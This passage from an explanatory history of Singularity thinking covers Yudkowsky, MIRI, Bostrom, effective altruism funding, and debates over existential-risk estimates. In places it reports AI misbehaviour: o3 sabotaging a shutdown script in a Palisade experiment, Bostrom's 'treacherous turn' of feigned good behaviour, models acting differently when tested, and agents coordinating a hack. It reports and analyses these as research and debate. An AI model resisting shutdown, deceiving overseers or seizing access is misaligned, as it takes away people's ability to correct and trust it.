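| 3rd | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.88 | 4.1 |
| 5th | 0.13 | 3.9 | 0.59 | 5.4 |
| 10th | 0.004 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 8.0 |
| 20th | 0.000004 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 13.0 |

With the fixed work included, every doubling takes at least six months. Growth is still fast, a thousandfold in eight years, but it is exponential and has no singularity.

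Two days after his first message, Yudkowsky announced a web essay called "Staring into the Singularity". It gave an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Later that month, in a letter headed *Nanotechnology*, he estimated that the Singularity would arrive in about 2025. He put the human brain at 10^17 operations a second and the computers of the day at 10^12. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings, or 25 years at 18 months each, and the runaway would take three more years. He admitted that the argument was "actually totally implausible", partly because bacteria doubling in a dish do not outweigh the world after four days. The fastest supercomputer passed 10^17 operations a second in 2018 but could not do research on its own, so Hanson was right to separate computer power from smartness.

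### An institute to build it

The Extropian Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the Singularity. Yudkowsky turned it into a name for activists. His "Singularitarian Principles", published on 1 January 2000, describes a Singularitarian as someone who believes that the Singularity is a possible, natural and non-mystical event that would benefit the world, and who works to bring it about.

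Yudkowsky (2000) published a plan of action, *The Plan to Singularity*, on the same day. It proposed creating a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, then use its increased intelligence to redesign itself again. He set a target date of 2010 but preferred 2005, because he thought nanotechnology might soon destroy all life on Earth. At this stage he saw AI as a way to prevent that and hardly at all as a threat.

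Under Yudkowsky's plan, volunteers would write the core of the program in the open, as they had written the Linux operating system. Companies would then build an industry on it, beginning with tools that helped programmers find mistakes in their code. Programming tools did become one of AI's main products about twenty years later. Yudkowsky advised supporters to oppose any attempt to regulate AI and to evade the rules if opposition failed. He thought the project might have to move to Australia or China.

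In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its stated aim, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By January 2001 Yudkowsky (2001) was telling the Extropians that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary computers. That year the institute began developing a new programming language for building the AI, but it cancelled the project in 2003.

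### The change of mind

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays about his earlier mistakes. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs the argument that had convinced him in 1997 that building a superintelligence must be right. If life has no meaning, every choice has zero value, so that possibility can be ignored when comparing choices. If life does have a meaning, people need a superintelligence to find it, because they have failed for thousands of years to agree on what it is. Anyone who objected that the machine might wipe out humanity, he had thought, must be saying either that this would be right or that nothing is right.

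The argument leaves out a third possibility, that human lives matter but the machine does not care about them. Yudkowsky had assumed, without noticing, that any mind able to work out what was right would feel bound to do it.

In 2000, Yudkowsky took up the question of how to give an AI a morality. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalls treating "Friendly AI" only as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out a design for a benevolent machine, but he still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. He later thought that having a fallback had slowed him down, because he could concede a 10 per cent chance of error, then 20 per cent, without rethinking the plan.

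He did stop in late 2002, and *My Naturalistic Awakening* credits a science fiction story he was trying to write. The plot involved a device that forced events towards a particular outcome without thinking. Natural selection also produces very specific results without thinking, and humans produce them by thinking. Yudkowsky concluded that all three were "optimization processes", which squeeze the future into a narrow part of what is possible. In a machine of this kind, one part predicts the outcomes of actions and another ranks those outcomes, and a designer could put in any ranking. He re-examined his 1997 design and decided that it would have killed everyone by turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

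*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes Yudkowsky's decision to say he was not ready to write code. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He expected that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race. He also thought that people who worked on safety without a concrete design would miss important things. Another reader answered that there was no point in arriving sooner at a bad outcome. Both were right, and this made the problem much worse than the one Yudkowsky had started with, because a safe design does no good if a dangerous one is built first.

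### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Two claims underlie the new picture of danger. Bostrom gave them their names in 2012.

The orthogonality thesis says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Consider a machine that scores each possible action *a* by

EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) · U(o)

and takes the action with the highest score. Here o stands for a possible outcome, P(o|a) is the machine's estimate of how likely the action is to produce it, and U(o) is the value the machine gives it. A more intelligent machine has better estimates of P, but they tell it nothing about what U should be. Chess programs work in a similar way, searching ahead and scoring the positions they find. If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores, the program will search just as deeply for ways to lose. Yudkowsky's usual example is a superintelligence that values only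 paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them.

Some philosophers reject the thesis because they believe in objective moral truths. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. A fully rational person would surely give up this arbitrary attitude, and perhaps a superintelligence would give up paperclips for the same reason. This reply works only if reasoning alone can change what a mind ultimately wants. Nothing in the formula does that, though other kinds of mind might work differently. The thesis is also only that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible. How likely anyone is to build one depends on how engineers train their machines.

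Language models understand ordinary requests well without being superintelligent. This eases an old worry that programmers would have to spell out every human value in code, although a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too. Readers of *varieties of doom*, a post on LessWrong, have argued over whether Bostrom expected such understanding to come only with superintelligence, when it might be too late to correct the machine's goals.

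The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals give a machine reasons to do some of the same things. A machine told to calculate as many digits of pi as it can need not be hostile to people, but it can calculate more digits with more computers and none if someone switches it off. A machine with the goal of curing malaria would also need equipment and have to keep running. Both would have reason to resist a change of goal. Yudkowsky's example is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he does not want people to die and knows that he would kill them after taking it.

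A machine whose goal is to compute as many digits of pi as it can will always have a use for more computers, but one that needs only the first thousand digits will soon finish and have no further use for them. Other considerations, such as the risk of getting caught, can also outweigh a machine's reason to resist shutdown, although a machine far more capable than its makers would face less risk. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of mathematics problems and told it that the computer would shut down partway through. In 7 runs out of 100, the model sabotaged the shutdown script despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The thesis predicts this of a system whose goal is to finish its task, but the experiment does not show that the model had any aim beyond the next few problems.

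If both theses hold, somebody has to choose the machine's goal well and make sure the machine keeps that goal as it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the machine should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He did not consider choosing the goal the most urgent part of the problem.

Keeping a self-improving machine's goal stable raises a puzzle in mathematical logic. Suppose a machine will replace itself only with a successor whose reasoning it can prove to be sound. If the successor uses the same rules of proof, the machine has to prove that whatever those rules prove is true. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, rules this out. It implies that a consistent system of arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only when it can already prove P itself. The machine must therefore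 give each successor weaker rules than its own, or take something on trust. The theorem shows that this obvious way of guaranteeing safe self-improvement fails, but not that safe self-improvement is impossible, since people take their own reasoning on trust every day.

### The debate with Hanson

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to their 1996 argument on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI suddenly improving itself at enormous speed. He thought that a single project, perhaps a small one, might build a machine that went from obscurity to overwhelming power before anyone else caught up. Hanson also expected machines to speed up economic growth dramatically, but he thought the gains would spread across many firms and countries.

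Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and work in secret until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea. He argued that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

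Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not improved the brains of the people using them. If a tool speeds up only a tenth of a job, output rises by at most about 11 per cent, however fast the tool is. An AI that improved its own thinking would speed up the rest of the job too. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he asked how much faster chips would improve if Intel's engineers could use computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that nobody could copy them. He thought anyone who expected a tenfold speed-up would be very wrong. Computers played a fairly small part in designing computers, so the steady pace of Moore's law was weak evidence about a world in which computers did all the designing.

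Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on many of the factors that decide how far a leader pulls ahead. The lead will be larger if success depends on a few crucial design choices, and smaller if rivals can copy the leader's ideas or if the leader needs their products. Hanson argued that information had leaked more freely with each great change in history. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated all its competitors, whereas farming and industry spread from one people to another. Yudkowsky gave more weight to how quickly a competitor's output could improve the competitor itself, which he thought explained why human brains had taken over the planet and Engelbart had not. He added that a good design can spread to everyone, but an AI that seizes the world's poorly defended computers can keep others from using them. Hanson saw no reason for an AI to gain a bigger advantage than a team of people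 with good tools. He later called growth as uneven as Yudkowsky described "implausibly extreme", a remark quoted in the critical wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

Developments since then have supported Hanson's view of who builds AI. The strongest systems come from large companies that spend billions of dollars on equipment, buy their chips from other companies and use ideas that rivals publish or soon rediscover. Several of these companies have models of similar ability, and none has stayed far ahead of the rest for long.

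Yudkowsky did better than Hanson at predicting what the machines would be like. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project in which people typed in common-sense knowledge one fact at a time, and he thought detailed simulations of human brains were a likely route to machine intelligence, but neither approach produced today's AI. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game of Go by playing only against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol the year before. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple general method could overtake much accumulated human knowledge. However, Go is easy to practise alone because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. Language models use a single general method of the sort Yudkowsky expected, but they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which supplied the many small insights that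 Hanson emphasised.

None of this settles whether a self-improving AI could outpace everyone else, because machines did little AI research until recently. According to the same wiki article, Yudkowsky said in 2016 that the world would probably have ended before anyone could test Hanson's theory.

### Teaching people to think about it

By 2003 Yudkowsky had decided that the institute needed exceptionally bright programmers and that a book on rationality might attract them. After years of failing to interest people in the problem, he came to think that they lacked the basic ideas needed to follow his arguments. From 2006 he wrote hundreds of essays, now known as the Sequences, for Overcoming Bias. In February 2009 he used them to start LessWrong, a website where anyone could post.

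One of the essays is about a survey that asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They seemed to be responding to the picture of one suffering bird and ignoring the number. Yudkowsky thought people made the same mistake about human extinction, which they found too large to feel strongly about.

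His own history gave him another reason to teach reasoning. In 1997 he was good at refuting other people's arguments but had never applied that skill to his own. Most engineers can recover from such lapses because a failed test shows them their error. Yudkowsky believed that the builders of a superintelligence might not survive their first serious mistake, so they would have to reason correctly beforehand. A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* compared this plan to preparing for the Great American Novel by thinking about it very hard for a lifetime. The training is hard to evaluate because people reasoning about an event that has never happened get little feedback.

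LessWrong succeeded in creating a community. Members met in person, ran yearly surveys and in 2012 set up the Center for Applied Rationality to teach workshops. Many came for the discussions of psychology or probability and had no particular interest in AI. Timelines notes that the institute described the site as a key place to recruit staff, and several of the institute's larger donors first heard of it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky published online between 2010 and 2015.

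### The Singularity Summits and a new name

The institute, which feared careless AI development, reached a wider public through the Singularity Summit, a conference it held at Stanford in 2006 and then every year from 2007 to 2012. The investor Peter Thiel had begun to fund the institute shortly before the first Summit. Chalmers's talk at the 2009 meeting became his paper on the intelligence explosion. In 2010 Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis used the Summit to meet Thiel, who became one of the first investors in their company, DeepMind, which is now racing with others to build AI.

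The institute's purpose had changed in the meantime. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, Kurzweil's training company, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Yudkowsky complained that the word "Singularity" had picked up unsavoury associations and told readers to forget it. MIRI cut back its publicity and concentrated on the mathematics of Friendly AI, including the puzzle about successors. Its 2013 mission statement still included creating a superhuman intelligence with "humane, stable goals", if that proved necessary.

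### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Within ten years Yudkowsky had concluded that the mathematics would not be ready in time. Companies were building ever stronger neural networks that nobody fully understood, and little of MIRI's research applied to them. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs. MIRI turned from research to persuading governments and the public, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

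The book argues that engineers do not choose the goals of a modern AI. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, which may leave it with drives that only happened to produce good behaviour there. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. People ended up liking sweet food and sex, and later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraceptives. A superintelligence might satisfy its own drives in ways just as foreign to its training. Whatever those drives were, it would want resources that people need to live, by instrumental convergence, and people would not get a second attempt at building one safely.

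They propose an international treaty under which governments would monitor large collections of AI chips, and suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient methods. Countries would have to be ready to destroy a data centre that broke the rules, even in a state that had not signed. In 2000, Yudkowsky had told his supporters to evade regulation, and in a 2016 interview with Scientific American he still thought that no law could delay AI for very long.

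*The Stories We Govern By* objects that MIRI's recent writing, like that of its opponents, presents technology's path as already fixed and so narrows the policy debate. This is only partly fair to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is conditional, and the treaty the book proposes makes sense only if people can still choose not to build superintelligence.

Among reviewers from the rationalist world, the blogger Scott Alexander recommended the book and accepted that the danger was serious. He was less convinced by its fictional account of an AI takeover, which relies heavily on one company's sudden technical breakthrough. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, made a related criticism in a much less favourable review. She argued that the claim that people get only one attempt originally rested on the intelligence explosion, and that the book still needs such a sudden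 jump but hardly defends it. If AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. That would weaken the book's case considerably, unless the weaker systems behaved well only because they were not yet able to take over.

The philosopher William MacAskill thought the book moved too quickly from imperfect goals to catastrophic ones. He also found the comparison with evolution misleading because developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately examine a model, test it in situations they design and retrain it when they dislike the result. Such tests give developers an advantage, but a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently afterwards.

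Many rationalists have never shared Yudkowsky's certainty. In LessWrong's 2013 survey, 14 per cent of 1,636 respondents picked unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100, while 23 per cent picked an engineered pandemic. Opinion has shifted since, but prominent rationalists still disagree with him. In 2022 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, published a long list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. He expected more gradual progress than Yudkowsky did and thought that AI systems could do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. The following year he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which arranged with companies to test their models before release.

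## Nick Bostrom, effective altruism and longtermism

Yudkowsky thought people find human extinction too large to feel strongly about. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had argued with him on the Extropians' mailing list, tried to calculate how much would be lost. His answer gave people who took the Singularity seriously a reason to put money and careers into making it safe. Bostrom became a transhumanist in the 1990s, when, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, the movement was "fractious" and "quasi-utopian". In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied threats to human survival until the university closed it in 2024.

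### Counting the people who might live

Bostrom (2003) began *Astronomical Waste* by pointing out that starlight is going unused when an advanced civilisation could use it to support people. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars, and supposed that ten billion people could live around each, or 10^23 people at a time. If each lives for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If people could live as computer simulations instead, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

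Bostrom concluded from this that preventing extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, even though the argument seems to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste very little of their resources, while extinction would waste all of them. If the resources last a billion years, reducing the risk of never using them by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, or 1 per cent of that time. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants as much total well-being as possible should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

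People who care only about those who exist now, or who will exist anyway, need not agree. On their view, extinction would cut about 40 years from the life of each of the six billion people alive in 2003, a loss Bostrom considered roughly comparable to the harm from poverty and disease. The paper first mentions the Singularity here. Citing Vinge, Bostrom suggested that a "singularity" or a breakthrough against ageing might let some living people survive to enjoy the settled galaxies, and he thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1 per cent. Anyone who hopes for this has a reason to hurry, because they will die of old age if the technology comes too late. People who agree on every fact about AI can therefore disagree about how fast to build it, because they differ over whose lives count.

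Later writers mostly kept the part of Bostrom's argument about extinction. The reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that they usually use the phrase for the value lost by never settling space, whereas Bostrom used it for the value lost through delay.

In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom showed that the numbers are enormous even if nobody leaves Earth. Suppose the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for 100 years. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the number of future lives is

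10^9 × 10^7 = 10^16

A millionth of a percentage point is 10^−8. Cutting the risk of extinction by that much therefore saves, on average,

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

So a project with almost no effect on the risk of extinction would do as much good as saving a hundred million people.

This sum depends on moral premises as well as a population estimate. One is that creating a happy life is about as valuable as saving one. The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected this in 1973, arguing that morality favours making existing people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. Another premise is that future lives count in full. If their value falls by 1 per cent for each year into the future, 10^16 lives count for only as much as about a billion present ones. Longtermists reply that a death in a thousand years will be just as bad for the person who dies as a death today, which seems right. Narveson's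 objection is harder to answer, because a person who never exists loses nothing.

### *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) avoided the word "singularity" because, he said, people had used it in too many senses and it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura" of technological utopia. He kept only the idea of an intelligence explosion.

Bostrom began with the history of economic growth. Early humans took about a million years to increase their productive capacity enough to support another million people. By 5000 BCE this took two centuries, and the modern economy does it every 90 minutes. But he put little weight on such figures and wrote that the case for taking superintelligence seriously did not depend on fitting curves to them. He was also wary of predicted dates. Since the 1940s, forecasters had kept placing human-level AI about twenty years ahead, which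 he called a "sweet spot", near enough to get attention but far enough away for the necessary breakthroughs to seem possible. He reported a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, but thought the experts should have given later dates more probability.

For the speed of the explosion he offered a rough formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

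Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Once a machine does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls steadily as intelligence rises, growth is hyperbolic. Bostrom's formula can therefore produce a mathematical singularity, even though he avoided the word. He gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance near the human level, such as the ease of buying more hardware, but he had no measurements.

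Bostrom also dropped Vinge's limit on prediction. He reasoned about what a superintelligence would do from the premises that it might have almost any goal and would probably want resources and survival. He warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak, to avoid being switched off, and stops behaving well once nobody can resist it. He also thought the first project to build a superintelligence might gain enough of a lead to control the world, creating a single authority with no rivals, which he called a singleton. Nobody could correct a singleton with bad goals, but one with good goals could protect people from other dangers for as long as it lasted.

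Near the end of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. He advises slowing down where possible and solving the problem of controlling a superintelligent machine before anyone builds one.

### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

Effective altruism grew partly out of a much more cautious approach to charity. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell to find charities that could show how much good they did per dollar. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The movement took the name "effective altruism" in 2011.

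People from Yudkowsky's circle told Karnofsky about AI as early as 2007. He found the subject fascinating, but in a 2010 post for GiveWell he said the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. He attended that year's Singularity Summit to learn more.

In 2012 Karnofsky published a long criticism of the institute on LessWrong. He asked readers to imagine that it had designed a superintelligence with a "Friendly" goal and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. He argued that a small mistake could be fatal and that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

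Karnofsky also argued that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it, whereas an agent carries out the best-scoring action itself. He thought a very intelligent tool could help people solve the safety problem, so the institute might be increasing the danger by concentrating on agents. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and commented that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

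Four years later, Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, wrote that he now saw AI risk as an important cause. He gave his reasons at greater length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that AI experts ignored the institute because they knew of strong objections. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people in the field and found that most had not thought about the problem. He had also expected researchers to ignore or ridicule *Superintelligence*. Instead, the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that aligning machines with human values was a problem, and Karnofsky saw no critic raise his distinction between tools and agents. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which seemed to make agents easier to build than tools.

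The researchers' silence was poor evidence for Yudkowsky's arguments, since people who have not considered a claim can't confirm it, but it did undermine Karnofsky's main reason for dismissing those arguments. His distinction between tools and agents was better than its reception suggested. The first popular chatbots were close to tools and much safer than a machine that acts alone. But companies soon turned them into agents, because customers want software that does work as well as describing it. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions that OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face that year, which lasted several days. Karnofsky had considered in 2012 that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He thought the remedy would be security measures, since people that reckless were unlikely to use a theory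 of Friendliness.

### The money

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Karnofsky helped to create out of GiveWell, mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 it gave $500,000 to MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, "despite strong reservations" about MIRI's research. It gave MIRI a three-year grant of $3.75 million in October 2017, another $2.65 million in 2019, and then $7.7 million in its next grant.

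The foundation gave far more to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory building AI. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million over three years, which began a partnership between the two organisations. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Supporters hoped the grant would make a leading developer more careful. Critics of effective altruism see it as funding for the race it was supposed to make safer, and it could have done both.

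In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, set up a fund that became a second large source of money for longtermist projects. It had committed about $160 million by September. The funding ended when his exchange, FTX, collapsed in November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and by late 2026 it was on course to exceed $1 billion for the year. It approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, for Resolution, a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, 12 days after the first conversation about it. The *AI safety funder bulletin* expects the next largest funder, Longview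 Philanthropy, to direct about $350 million in 2026. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI less than $15 million in total up to the $7.7 million grant.

### Ord's estimates

Bostrom had argued that even a tiny reduction in existential risk was valuable. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argued that the risk was also substantial, estimating a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. He put the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, more than half of the total. His estimates for other risks were 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

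Ord presented these figures as his own rough judgements, and wrote that the total depends heavily on the few largest risks, which are "among the least well understood". A passage quoted in *Critical review of The Precipice* makes this point. Estimates of asteroid risk come from craters and telescope surveys, but no comparable record exists for superintelligence. The post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* criticised several of Ord's numbers, yet its author reported moving a long way towards them simply because Ord was intelligent and had studied the subject for longer. If many readers defer to Ord in this way, agreement within the movement is weaker evidence than the number of people who agree would suggest.

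In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that climate risk had fallen since *The Precipice* was published, but that nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *The case for reducing existential risks*, from the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the present as the start of the most dangerous epoch in history, because industrial growth has created threats far greater than natural ones.

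### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) extended Good's idea to dangers other than losing control of a superintelligence. They thought AI would likely produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and asked what else would go wrong if it did.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the growth of human and AI research effort. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Computing power for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the models become about ten times as efficient to run, so AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year. If the two kinds of effort were equal at some point, AI effort would be 25 times its starting level a year later and 625 times after two years, while human effort would have barely changed. The paper treats 25-fold growth as a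 low estimate, because better models could do work that no number of weaker ones could.

However, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect increased research effort to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development or particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments. They also say that the trends in computing will reach physical limits, but their conclusion only requires rapid growth to last for several years after AI matches human researchers.

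To show what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. Institutions would not speed up along with technology. They compare the effect to living through the twentieth century's inventions while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

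Besides a takeover by misaligned AI, the challenges they list include:

- new weapons, such as engineered diseases and swarms of drones;
- a seizure of power by the people who control superintelligence;
- the lock-in of one group's values for a very long time;
- digital minds that may deserve moral consideration;
- a race to claim resources in space;
- AI that distorts how people form their beliefs, or improves it;
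- the management of sudden abundance.

Many people who expect superintelligence think that only alignment matters, because an aligned machine could solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems will arrive before such a machine does, and that some solutions are available only in advance. For example, rival countries may agree to share power while neither knows who will be ahead, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards. Unlike Yudkowsky, who calls for a halt, they want governments to spread data centres across democratic countries, start work on rules for digital minds and outer space, and adopt AI tools that improve decisions.

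### Thorstad's objection

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford, showed that Ord's high estimate of risk and the huge future Bostrom describes can undermine each other, even though a greater danger to a greater good would seem to deserve more attention. He based his argument on a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

Suppose every century that humanity survives has value v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, of surviving two is (1 − r)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is

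v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

Now suppose people remove all of this century's risk but none of the later risk. Each term loses one factor of (1 − r), so the total becomes v/r. The gain is

v/r − v(1 − r)/r = v

That is the value of a single century, whatever the level of risk. The expected future grows from four centuries to five if r is 20 per cent, and from 99 to 100 if r is 1 per cent. Saving people once gains little in a very dangerous world, because those who survive this century will probably die out soon afterwards.

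The same reasoning changes the result of Bostrom's 2013 calculation. The project he considers reduces this century's existential risk by 10^−8, and each century contains 10^9 lives. The expected number of lives the project saves depends on the risk in later centuries.

| Extinction risk in each later century | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 |
| None for a billion years | 100,000,000 |

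At a constant risk of 20 per cent, the estimate falls from a hundred million lives to 50. That would still be a good result for a cheap project, but GiveWell's charities can compete with it.

Bostrom might answer that he meant the risk of extinction over the whole billion years. In a later paper on the mathematics of existential risk, outlined in a *Summary* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad criticises treating this cumulative risk as something one action could change. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving ten million centuries requires an average risk below two in a million per century. No project in 2026 can secure that by itself, because people not yet born would also have to keep the risk low.

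### A Singularity that ends the danger

Bostrom's argument again yields large numbers if risk is high now but will soon fall almost to zero and stay there. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Thorstad wrote on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics that nothing else could plausibly reconcile high present risk with an astronomical value for reducing it.

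The dangerous period must be short, and the risk after it must be extremely low. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity has a 13 per cent chance of surviving nine more centuries and about a 1 in 56,000 chance of surviving 49. A *Summary* of Thorstad's argument gives the conditions as fewer than 50 centuries of peril and then a risk below 1 per cent per century, with each century worth more than the last. In the table, where centuries do not gain in value, even a 1 per cent risk per century leaves Bostrom's figure 100,000 times too high.

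Ord accepts something like this hypothesis. He gives humanity about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe for good. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving 20 centuries would be under 3 per cent.

A Singularity would explain such a large fall in risk much better than space settlement or greater wisdom would. Settlements on other planets would protect people from asteroids, but not from a hostile superintelligence that could follow them. People might become wiser, but they have had nuclear weapons for eighty years without agreeing to give them up. A Singularity could come within decades, which would make the period of danger short, and a friendly superintelligence might then detect every secret weapon and prevent every war. The same event can therefore account for both the danger in Ord's estimate and the later safety that Bostrom's sum depends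 on.

There is little evidence for this good outcome. People would have to survive building a superintelligence, give it or its owners enough power to stop every other threat, and keep that arrangement working for millions of years. No human institution has lasted ten thousand years. Some longtermists answer that a machine could be far more stable than a government because it could store its goals in many copies and correct any errors. This is a reasonable argument that the goals could last, but it does not show that they would be good or that rivals could never defeat the machine. The challenges MacAskill and Moorhouse list also suggest that an intelligence explosion may create new dangers faster than it removes old ones.

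If only superintelligence can end the time of perils, a permanent ban on AI leaves humanity exposed to every other threat. The ban might still be right, but its defenders can't assume the safe, enormous future that superintelligence was supposed to provide. A temporary halt avoids this problem if people use the time to make superintelligence safe.

### Pascal's mugging

A longtermist only has to give the time of perils hypothesis some chance of being true. Suppose there is a 1 per cent probability that extinction risk disappears after this century, and otherwise it stays at 20 per cent. Bostrom's project then saves about a million lives on average, and almost all of that average comes from the unlikely case in which the risk disappears.

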